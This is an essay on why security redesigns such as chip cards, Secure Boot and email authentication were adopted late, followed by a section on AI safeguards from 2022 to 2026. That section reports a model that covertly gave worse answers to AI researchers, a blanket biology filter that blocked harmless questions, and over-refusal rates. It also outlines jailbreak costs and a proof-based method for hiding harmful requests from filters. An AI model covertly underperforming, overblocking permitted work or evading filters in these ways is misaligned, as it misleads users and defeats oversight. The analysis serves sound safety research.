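Identity checks can give companies far more information than they need. Murdoch and Anderson pointed out that 3-D Secure could send a description of the purchase to the customer's bank, and that the contractors running the checks saw details from many banks. SET had hidden the goods from the bank and the card number from the shop. Companies that check identity documents may also store the pictures, which hackers can then steal. In 2025 hackers broke into a contractor for the chat service Discord and may have obtained pictures of identity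 documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

Supporters of wallets reply that a shop can check a signed statement that someone is over 18 without keeping a copy of their passport. This improves privacy, but it doesn't make people anonymous. If a wallet shows the same signature to two websites, they can compare records and recognise the same person. To prevent this, issuers can supply many single-use credentials, or use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a valid signature exists without revealing it. In 2024 a group of cryptographers criticised the EU's technical plans for not using zero-knowledge methods.

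Other people can't complete the checks at all. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity. Others lack a suitable phone, or the software fails to match their faces. NIST's guidelines allow a trusted person to help such applicants and include ways to prove identity without face recognition. The EU's law protects people who choose not to use a wallet. These alternatives help only if companies keep them available and staff them properly, which costs money and benefits few of their customers.

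Governments could also use verified identity to watch or silence people. In 2007 South Korea began requiring users of large websites to verify their identity before posting comments. Hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from one internet company in 2011, and the next year the country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement because it restricted free speech. The EU's law partly addresses this concern by letting people use pseudonyms unless another law requires their real identity, but governments can add such requirements later.

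How people weigh these risks seems to depend partly on who runs the system. In 2021, 64% of Swiss voters rejected an electronic identity that private companies would have issued. In 2025, 50.4% accepted one issued by the state.

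## What caused the delays

Engineers knew how to build each of these structural defences years before most people used them. The table shows how long adoption took for start-up checks, payment cards and email.

| Defence | Design published | First wide deployment | Default or requirement | Gap from design to requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up checks on PCs | 1996 (AEGIS) | 2012 | 2012, for the Windows 8 logo | 16 years |
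| Chip cards in France | By 1984 | 1992 | 1992, on every new card | At least 8 years |
| Chip cards in Britain | 1990s (EMV) | 2003–2006 | 2006 | About 10 years |
| Chip cards in the United States | 1990s (EMV) | 2015 onwards | 2015, through a liability shift | About 20 years |
| SPF for email | 2003 | By 2015 | 2024, for bulk senders | 21 years |
| DMARC for email | 2012 | 2018, in the US government | 2024, for bulk senders | 12 years |

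The length of each delay depends on the starting date chosen. AEGIS was a research design that needed a modified BIOS and an extra card. Manufacturers had no common standard for Secure Boot until 2011, and they adopted it within about a year. American card networks cannot blame their delay on a missing standard. The Congressional Research Service dates the EMV specifications to the 1990s, and by 2015 British shops had required chip cards for nine years.

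Five explanations could account for the gaps. More than one can be true, and each fits some of these histories better than others.

### The costs fell on other people

Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that security tends to fail when the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer if it fails. One of his examples was British cash machine fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute it to *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became careless.

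Anderson applied similar reasoning to Windows. An operating system needs programs, so its maker has to attract software developers, and compulsory security rules make developers' work harder. Anderson therefore considered it rational for Microsoft to sell Windows 95 and 98 with little security, even though users bore the consequences. Anderson and Moore write that such a company often ignores security while winning the market, then adds a lot later to make it harder for customers to leave.

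Buyers could not easily correct this by paying more for safer software, because they could not tell which software was safer. Anderson and Moore compare the problem to a used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof. Half the cars are worth $2,000 and half $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average of $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on sale and the price falls to about $1,000. A software company that spends more on security struggles to recover the money for the same reason.

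Online card payments fit this explanation best. Shops bore the fraud losses, but only banks could give customers a better way to prove who they were. Bank transfers also fit, since British banks strengthened their controls when they had to refund the victims of scams.

Who paid for fraud only partly explains why the United States was slow to adopt chip cards. American banks paid more than half of all card fraud losses and still waited about 20 years to adopt them. Shops had less reason to buy chip terminals, because banks generally paid when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. When that rule was about to change, Fortune's *U.S. stores are about to pay up for security* (2015) described many retailers as "very, very unhappy".

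Secure Boot is the case least explained by who paid for infected computers. The same people still paid in 2012, but manufacturers adopted Secure Boot because they needed it to get the Windows 8 logo.

### Early adopters gained little

Some defences give users little benefit until other people use them too. In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) model each user as weighing the cost of adopting a protocol against a benefit that grows as others adopt it.

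Suppose adopting a defence costs an organisation 30 and pays 100 times the share of other organisations that have adopted it. If x is that share, adopting is worthwhile when:

100x > 30

The tipping point is 30% adoption. If 10% of the others have adopted, the benefit is 10, so nobody else joins, but at 40% the benefit is 40, so everyone joins. Each organisation would be 70 better off if all of them adopted, but adoption never starts because the first to adopt would lose 30.

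A mandate changes this by penalising organisations that do not adopt. If the penalty is p, adopting is worthwhile when:

100x + p > 30

A subsidy has a similar effect because it reduces the cost.

| Change | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Subsidy of 20 | 10% |
| Penalty of 10 for not adopting | 20% |
| Penalty of 35 for not adopting | None: even the first organisation gains by adopting |

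A liability shift works like a penalty whose size depends on how much fraud the organisation suffers. The penalty can grow as others adopt the defence, because criminals concentrate on the remaining targets. Suppose an organisation without the defence must now pay fraud losses of 10 + 20x, where x is the share of organisations that have adopted it. Adopting is then worthwhile when 100x + 10 + 20x > 30, so the tipping point falls to about 17%.

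A government could also order only some organisations to adopt. In this example, ordering 31% of them would be enough, because the rest would then adopt voluntarily.

Real organisations have different costs, so adoption can also stall halfway. Suppose half of them pay 5 to adopt and the other half pay 55, which keeps the average at 30. Once slightly more than 5% have adopted, the rest of the low-cost half joins. Adoption then stops at 50%, because a benefit of 50 does not cover a cost of 55. A penalty of 10 for not adopting would lead everyone to adopt. The low-cost half would adopt immediately, and the others would follow because the benefit of 50 plus the avoided penalty of 10 exceeds their cost of 55.

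SPF may have followed a similar pattern. By 2020 only about half of popular websites used it, and adopting email authentication was far harder for an old bank than for a young company.

Email recipients who cannot tell whether a sender normally signs have to accept unsigned mail, including forgeries, or lose contact with everyone who does not sign. Ozment and Schechter described this problem six years before DMARC and wanted domains to announce securely that they authenticate their mail. DMARC policies later gave domains a way to make such an announcement.

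Their proposal relied on DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the internet's directory, but DNSSEC also struggled to attract early adopters. One of the engineers responsible for the directory's standards saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for the organisations that run domains such as .com. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds internet projects, reports that only about 6% of the million most popular domains had fully set up DNSSEC by June 2022. It blames this largely on a step that often has to be done by hand.

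A mandate can also cover too few organisations. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and lets browsers check a site's identity. HTTPS requires a certificate, and by 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com domains. HTTPS became normal for other websites only after a non-profit began giving certificates away and browsers began marking sites without HTTPS as insecure.

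Email authentication fits this explanation best. Chip cards also fit, because a card's chip is useless in a shop without a terminal that can read it. French banks solved this problem by acting together. Secure Boot fits worst, because it protects a computer even if no other computer has it, although Microsoft and a limited number of manufacturers had to cooperate to introduce it.

### Lock-in

An early choice can also become harder to change as more people build on it. David illustrates this with an urn containing balls of different colours. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time. The economist Brian Arthur and his colleagues proved that if this feedback is strong enough, one colour's share eventually approaches 100%, though nobody can know at the start which colour it will be. According to Liebowitz and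 Margolis, Arthur argued in 1989 that a market can settle on an inferior technology in this way.

David's typewriter example also shows why companies may adapt to an old system instead of replacing it. By the 1890s, manufacturers could change a typewriter's keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn to type, so makers of rival machines offered the QWERTY layout. Antivirus companies made a similar choice when they adapted their scanners to existing Windows programs.

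Security companies had their own investments in detection. They employed analysts trained to recognise attacks and sold subscriptions to updates. Testers compared products by the share of known malware they detected, so defences that didn't try to identify malware scored poorly. All of this could have discouraged redesign, but there is little direct evidence that it did. Integrity checkers, for example, failed mainly because customers preferred scanners.

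Professional status may have favoured detection too. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (Slayton, 2021) traces the US military's computer security work since the late 1960s and finds that attacking adversaries or responding to intruders gained the status of "warfighting" more easily than reducing vulnerabilities did. *Rebecca Slayton*, a profile by Stanford University's security centre, CISAC, notes that security experts cannot prove that a system is secure. A team that fixes a flaw can rarely show which attack it prevented, so its success is harder to demonstrate than that of a team that expels an intruder.

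If companies rewarded people in the same way, ambitious employees had a reason to choose detection. But Slayton studied the armed forces, and the US Air Force had itself commissioned the 1972 plan for a secure operating system. Her findings make this cause plausible but don't show that it delayed any of the three redesigns.

Liebowitz and Margolis object that the persistence of an early choice does not prove that it was inefficient. It may be as good as the alternatives, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because they happened to start that way. Even if the choice turns out to be worse, they call it a mistake only if people could have known this and had a feasible alternative. An alternative is also not better if getting everyone to switch would cost more than it saved. Similarly, a company that has already paid for a machine should keep using it, even if newer ones are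 better, as long as running it costs less than buying and running a replacement.

Economists still disagree about whether the QWERTY typewriter keyboard is an example of harmful lock-in. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that QWERTY and its foreign versions were highly efficient solutions to their users' problems. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, argues that critics have misunderstood what the theory of path dependence implies for policy. The theory can help researchers decide where to look for lock-in in security, but the typewriter is weak evidence that lock-in caused harm there.

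In these histories, the American magnetic stripe is the best example of lock-in. Cards and terminals had to work together, the country had more than a billion cards, and shops had already paid for their equipment. But the delay was not clearly a mistake, because the available estimates suggest that chips would have taken more than four years to pay for themselves.

Detection made it easier to keep existing systems, such as the magnetic stripe, the SMTP mail protocol and people's Windows programs. People were much more attached to these systems than to the detection tools, and they could improve security without giving up the tools. Spam filters are the clearest example. A mail provider could start checking SPF records and keep its filter, which became more useful as a result. The same was true of fraud scores and virus scanners.

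### Unfinished designs and side effects

The redesigns may have been delayed because they were not ready or would have caused too much harm. Engineers who tried to agree on an email authentication standard in 2004 had good reasons for caution, because they could not settle which address to check and both main designs had trouble with forwarded mail. In 2014, Yahoo's strict authentication policy disrupted mailing lists as well.

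The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues more generally, in *How to live and prosper with insecure cyberinfrastructure*, that people cannot build secure systems and could not live with them if they did. The US Navy's experiment with secure email, which was almost unusable, gives some support to the claim that people could not live with secure systems. The claim that people cannot build them is too sweeping if it means that structural defences never work. A chip card is not perfectly secure, but a thief cannot copy its secret key from a recorded payment.

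Some of the harmful side effects of security features benefit the companies that design them. Anderson argued that companies often use these features to gain a monopoly, charge different customers different prices or pass risks to others. A supplier of authentication chips told him that some printers lowered their resolution from 1,200 to 300 dots per inch when they detected a rival's toner cartridge. Microsoft's Passport, which let people use one account on many websites, also let Microsoft collect information about their shopping.

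These examples gave critics of trusted computing a reason to ask whom its restrictions would serve. By 2012 Microsoft had answered some of their objections to Secure Boot by requiring that ordinary PCs let users turn it off.

This explanation fits email before 2012 best, because SPF and DKIM alone did not stop anyone from forging the address that recipients see. A 2009 addition to DKIM was meant to close this gap, but hardly anyone used it. The explanation fits American chip cards worst. By 2015 people in Britain had been using EMV cards every day for years, and the cards' known weaknesses were less serious than those of the magnetic stripe. Chip payments could be slow, as Target's customers found in about 2004, but this was a modest drawback for the country as a whole.

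Adoption could go ahead before designers had removed every side effect. Revoking a boot program can still stop a legitimate computer from starting, and mailing-list operators could not prevent Yahoo from adopting its strict policy.

### Losses that people could tolerate

Detection may have kept losses low enough to delay a redesign. Odlyzko made this case in his 2019 essay "Cybersecurity is not very important". In the abstract, which appears in Improbable Research's *How much cybersecurity is enough to save the world?* (2019), he points out that the world was doing well despite a rising number of security breaches and had avoided the often-predicted digital catastrophes.

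Odlyzko developed the argument in a Communications of the ACM interview with the computer scientist Peter Denning, *An interview with Andrew Odlyzko on cyber security* (Denning and Odlyzko, 2019). Most organisations face ordinary crime and ordinary mistakes, which existing measures keep within bounds. Organisations could have prevented most of the damaging attacks with well-known methods, but they did not think the risk justified the expense. Odlyzko said their decisions implied that security was "important but not urgent". He expected defenders to stay ahead of criminals without radical changes to the internet or operating systems.

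Tolerating outages can be cheaper than preventing them for some companies but not for others. Matthew Hackling, a consultant who worked at Deloitte, wrote in 2005 about a manufacturer that could manage without its computer network for up to three days. Losing the network for about a day each year was cheaper than spending millions on new routers, computers and connections. Hackling also advised a bank that expected news of an outage to change the value of its shares by millions of dollars, so the bank spent heavily on security.

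American payment cards fit this explanation best. Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block*, argue that a payment system should not aim for zero fraud, because eliminating the last of it would make cards too expensive and inconvenient. Fast, cheap telecommunications let American banks analyse payments as they happened, so they gained less from chips than European banks did. Fraud on American credit cards had fallen by about 70% in the 20 years to 2012, before most cards had chips.

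The same reasoning can explain why waiting stopped making sense once criminals could steal card data in bulk. Secure Boot has a similar history. Scanners were a reasonable defence against most malware, but malware that loaded before Windows could interfere with them.

Email is the weakest case for explaining the delays by saying that the losses were acceptable. A domain owner might easily tolerate forged mail because the recipients bore most of the losses. Low spending on security shows only that the losses were acceptable to whoever set the budget. Without figures for both the losses and the costs of better security, almost any delay can be called reasonable afterwards.

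### What ended each delay

Most of these delays ended when a company, a group of companies or a government set terms that others could not easily refuse.

| Redesign | Who set the terms | How they did it |
|---|---|---|
| French chip cards, 1992 | Banks, acting together | Put a chip on every new card |
| British chip and PIN, 2005–2006 | Banks | Moved fraud losses to shops without chip terminals, then required PINs |
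| Secure Boot, 2012 | Microsoft | Made it a condition of using the Windows 8 logo |
| American chip cards, 2015 | Card networks | Moved some counterfeit losses to shops without chip terminals |
| Strong customer authentication, 2019–2020 | European Union | Made it a legal requirement for banks |
| Email authentication, 2024–2025 | Google, Yahoo and Microsoft | Delayed or refused mail from bulk senders who did not comply |

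The move to chip cards did not always require government action. The chairman of the House Small Business Committee told a hearing that private companies, not regulation, drove the change in the United States. The Kansas City Fed notes that government initiatives or mandates often drove it in other countries.

Most of these organisations had the power to act for years before they used it, so power alone does not explain the timing. They acted when the necessary parts were available and the change would help them too. Microsoft could build on the new UEFI firmware, and it wanted to protect its checks on Windows drivers from malware that loaded earlier. Google and Yahoo could use DMARC to identify senders more reliably, which made their filters more effective.

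Major attacks had less effect than one might expect. In *What Will It Take?*, Schneier writes that he has waited decades for an incident big enough to make governments take security seriously. Even the 2015 theft of personal information about some 22 million Americans with security clearances was not enough. The theft of Target's data in 2013 did not prompt the card networks' plans, which they had already announced. Attacks had more influence when they hurt an organisation that could change the rules. Yahoo, for example, adopted its strict email policy while criminals were sending forged messages to its users' friends.

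The terms also had to be easy enough to meet. SET and 3-D Secure both protected shops from some fraud losses, but only 3-D Secure, which required just a password from customers, spread widely. *Optional Security Is Not*, a draft discussed by engineers on an IETF mailing list, recommends paying people when their natural incentives are too weak and coordinating action when a change will break existing systems.

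A liability shift has an advantage over a direct order because, as Cooper and Zywicki point out, each shop knows its own costs and risks better than a regulator does. A shop with heavy fraud losses can buy chip terminals quickly, while one with little fraud can wait. American shops with higher fraud losses did tend to move to chips faster. But the method works only if people know about the rule. In a survey that the committee's chairman cited, 23% of small employers who accepted electronic payments knew nothing about chip cards.

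The organisations that ended the delays also decided how far the redesign would go. Google and Yahoo accepted a DMARC policy of "none", and American card networks kept the magnetic stripe and did not require PINs. Cooper and Zywicki defend the choice not to require PINs, partly because they expected newer methods such as Apple Pay to make PINs obsolete. They suspect large shops lobbied for PINs mainly because banks charge shops lower fees on debit payments made with a PIN.

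The shops had a financial interest, but so did the banks that collected the higher fees. Shops and customers bore more of the fraud losses on the debit networks that traditionally used signatures.

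## 2022 to 2026: filters around AI models

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI developers have mainly used two defences against people who want help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. They train the model to refuse, and they add filters that block harmful requests or answers. Both are forms of detection because they depend on recognising what is harmful.

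### Refusal training and safety classifiers

In *refusal training*, a developer gives a model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes the model's behavior but doesn't remove its dangerous knowledge, which someone may still reach with a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

Refusal training works badly when people ask the same question for good and bad reasons. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. They could be preparing for the Fourth of July or building a bomb. A model that can only answer fully or refuse will either let down people planning a display or help people building a bomb. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began training its models to keep the answer safe instead of simply accepting or refusing the request. Such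 a model might give general safety advice and leave out the exact figures.

A *safety classifier* is a separate model, or a probe on the main model, that judges whether a request or answer should be blocked. Developers who rely on *post-hoc filtering* add classifiers around a finished model instead of changing what the model can or will do. They can then update the filter without retraining the main model, which is far larger. A classifier can sit in several places:

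| What the classifier examines | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The request, before the model answers | The harm may appear only in the answer |
| The answer | "Yes, the second one" means little without the question |
| The request and answer together | This takes more computation |
| The model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while it works | Only someone with access to the inside of the model can do this |

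### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a system called Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. It works in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a group that includes nerve agents.
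2. A language model uses the rules to generate a large number of example requests and answers, both harmless and harmful.
3. Anthropic trains a classifier on these examples.
4. The classifier checks real conversations and blocks those that it scores as harmful.

Paul Graham's spam filter learned from thousands of real spam messages. Real requests for help with nerve agents are much rarer, so generated examples are useful for training a filter to catch them. If staff change a rule, they can also generate new examples to match it.

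According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of the jailbreak attempts in one test succeeded against a model without the classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that refusal training had missed. Anthropic also offered rewards for breaking the system, and participants found one *universal jailbreak*, the kind that worries developers most because the same method works for many different harmful requests.

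The first version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, and the model refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests.

### The cheaper version of January 2026

Anthropic's second version began with a classifier that examines the request and answer together. This cut successful attacks by more than half compared with checking them separately, but took 50% more computation. To reduce that, Anthropic put a check that needs much less computation in front of the classifier.

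This first check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations. Claude has already calculated these numbers to write its answer, so the probe only has to multiply each one by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are activations, and Anthropic sets the weights (w) and the constant (b) by training on examples. If the score is high, a second stage examines the exchange more carefully with both the probe and a larger classifier. Anthropic found that each caught attacks the other missed, and it considers a probe harder to fool than a classifier that reads only the text.

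Two stages cost little because the larger classifier examines few exchanges. Suppose it would add 40% to the cost of running the model if it examined every exchange, but the probe sends it only 2% of them. It then adds 0.8%. If the classifier blocks 2.5% of the harmless exchanges it receives, users see a refusal in only 0.05% of all harmless exchanges. The probe can produce many false positives without causing many refusals, because a flag only leads to another check.

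The real system has similar totals. It adds about 1% to computation, roughly 40 times less than running the larger classifier on everything would. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the first version. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. No attack produced answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

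Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, most refusals can be false alarms, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, and one in a million is dangerous. Even if the system blocks all 100 dangerous conversations, it also blocks about 50,000 harmless ones, so only 0.2% of its refusals are justified. Wrongly blocking a conversation may be only a small annoyance, though, while missing a dangerous one could contribute to a disaster.

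### Fable 5 and the biology filter

Anthropic accepted a much higher rate of false positives when it released a more capable model. In April 2026, it had decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the company then released a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

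Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic redirected questions about cybersecurity and biology from its new model to a less capable one, Claude Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!* says that users received a message when this happened. Anthropic also offered the same underlying model as the new release, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved organisations under the name Claude Mythos 5.

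ARY News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with new Opus safeguards* reports that Anthropic expected the safeguards to activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The filter affected biologists much more than this average suggests, because it blocked almost every biology question. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even "What is protein?" triggered it at first.

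Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reasons for such a broad filter. The model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and the company's tests showed that it could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and useful work can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a toxic part of snake venom.

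As with suspicious card payments, the threshold for blocking a question should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose wrongly blocking a biology question costs $10 and a successful biological attack costs $1 billion. Anthropic should then block any question with more than about a one in 100 million chance of leading to an attack. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so a developer has to choose a safety margin by judgement. Sending a question to a weaker model instead of blocking it does less harm when the filter is wrong, because the user still gets an answer.

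Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. It instead blocked nearly all biology so that programmers and other users could use the model while the company improved the filter.

### The dispute over invisible safeguards

Under one safeguard, Fable 5 would give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models, without telling them it was doing so. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the *system card*, the document describing the model and its risks.

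The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academics could no longer test the model properly, since they would not know whether a poor answer reflected its real ability. Other users would have the same doubt.

Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its explanation. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it must be robust. It had thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. It now considered that choice "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to send such requests openly to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this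 category of restriction entirely.

Anthropic had a security reason for hiding whether a filter had acted. A virus writer benefits from seeing whether a scanner detects a new virus. Similarly, an attacker who can't see whether a filter has acted learns less from each attempt. But honest users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so the developer loses a way to find the filter's mistakes.

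On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July. The withdrawal was a far broader restriction than a classifier, because it also stopped people from using the models for harmless work. Anthropic has since released two newer versions, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

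### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology filter. Staff had rewritten its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

Users could now ask Fable 5 to explain a blood test, discuss symptoms or help them study biology, and doctors and nurses could get more help with their work. But the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecule design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not rely on the model. Anthropic planned to verify who they were and give them access.

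The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter acted, not how many dangerous requests it missed. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research questions, but it did not publish a false negative rate with the update. The company had improved the classifier's ability to tell harmless questions from risky ones, and had also reduced the range of questions it blocked as a precaution. A better classifier can block fewer harmless questions and also miss fewer dangerous ones, but with a narrower safety margin, a dangerous question that it misjudges is more likely to get through.

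### How well current safeguards work

The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, estimates what it would cost an attacker using FAR.AI's tools to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology. The full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the exact costs for the two weaker models.

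| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 |

The best safeguards therefore cost at least 50 times as much to break as Gemini's and 240 times as much as Grok's. An attacker can choose the weakest model that is capable enough, so one developer's good filter may only divert an attack to another model. FAR.AI found that every weakness was of a type that other developers already knew how to defend against, so Grok's and Gemini's weaknesses were not evidence that filtering could not work.

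But $14,000 is not much money for a government or a well-funded criminal group. The estimate also assumes an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI used a sample of known attacks and kept some back, so a model that passed could still have other weaknesses.

Newer models have replaced some of those in the July test. Gray Swan tests AI models for harmful capabilities, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan also held a public contest in November, in which participants made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. Of those attempts, 2.8% succeeded,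 and about a quarter of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once.

These rates are low for a single attempt, but a persistent attacker can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 2.9% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. However, a single success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, because making a weapon would require correct answers to many questions.

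A safeguard that blocked everything would score very well on these tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that also measures how often models answer harmless requests. The index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals withstand common jailbreaks, and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out disputed subjects such as political bias.

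Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters. It tests *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This is a fair test of what a determined attacker could do, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the classifier out. It also means that an open-weight model's score depends only on its training, while a filter can improve a closed model's score.

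### Prompts that a weaker filter can't recognise

Better engineering could improve many of these results, but it can't make a fast filter reliable for every possible model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

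Their proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator chooses two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, n, with a starting number, r. To find the solution, other people must square r again and again, t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

The creator can take a shortcut by using the secret primes:

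e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

solution = r^e mod n

For example, let p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who knows only that n = 55 has to square ten times to reach the solution, 16. The creator calculates that e = 24, finds the remainder of 2^24 directly, and also gets 16. The saving is tiny here, but if t is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings one after another, while the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications for primes of a realistic size.

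In outline, the proof has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts makes many random choices, such as whether to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". The attacker uses the bits from step 1 to make these choices, so the resulting prompt looks like any other prompt from the program.
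3. The model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. A fast filter cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one. If it could, it could also tell the puzzle from random bits without enough time to solve it, which contradicts the assumption about time-lock puzzles.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals, and that there are many different harmless prompts, which the filter has to let through. The speed assumption is realistic, since developers' filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters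 (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the largest models.

The least realistic part is the model, which Ball and colleagues designed to look for hidden puzzles and obey the requests inside them. They acknowledge that this may seem contrived, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by using a flaw that had seemed theoretical. These precedents are a good reason to take the result seriously, but they don't show how often such prompts would work on ordinary models.

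Cohen's proof that no virus detector is perfect applies even to detectors with unlimited time. But it shows only that each detector is wrong about at least one program, which an attacker has to write for that specific detector. The result by Ball and colleagues applies only to filters with limited time, and a filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle. For time-limited filters, it is the stronger result, because the same model and the same method of writing prompts defeat all of them, leaving them hardly better than guessing.

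Ball and colleagues also proved that a model could hide something harmful in an innocent-looking answer, and that even a filter with more computing power than the model might not find it. The result applies to harm that takes more computation to recognise than the filter can do, but that still becomes clear later in the real world. Many harmful answers, such as clear instructions for making a bomb, are much easier to recognise.

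Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability, and that filters need access to the inside of the model. The proof supports the claim that a filter outside the model needs computing power comparable to the model's if it has to withstand every possible attack. It does not establish how much a developer should spend in practice, where a filter that uses little computing power can still stop most attacks.

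The proof also doesn't rule out Anthropic's probe, which uses very little compute but reads the model's activations. If the model decrypted a hidden request, the probe could use the result without repeating the work. The proof doesn't establish whether the probe would classify the request as harmful.

In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) instead treat helpfulness and harmlessness as two conditions that an answer must meet, and prove that a designer can divide the work of meeting them between separate modules. This is compatible with Ball and colleagues' finding that a harmlessness module that uses little compute can't always work, because the proof shows how to combine modules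 that do work. Villa and colleagues also accept that no algorithm can define a correct or useful answer for a general-purpose system, so designers still have to decide what each module should aim for.

### The case for several layers

Developers don't expect any one filter to be perfect, so they combine several defences. *AI Security Leaderboard* compares this with an aeroplane that can land safely after one engine fails. Suppose refusal training, a probe and a larger classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 0.1%:

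0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

This argument is weak because it assumes that the layers fail independently. An aeroplane's engines usually fail for unrelated reasons, but an attacker looks for a request that gets past every layer. If all three layers miss the same 10% of attacks, the second and third stop no attacks that the first would miss. Layers therefore help most when they use different information, as Anthropic's probe and text classifier do.

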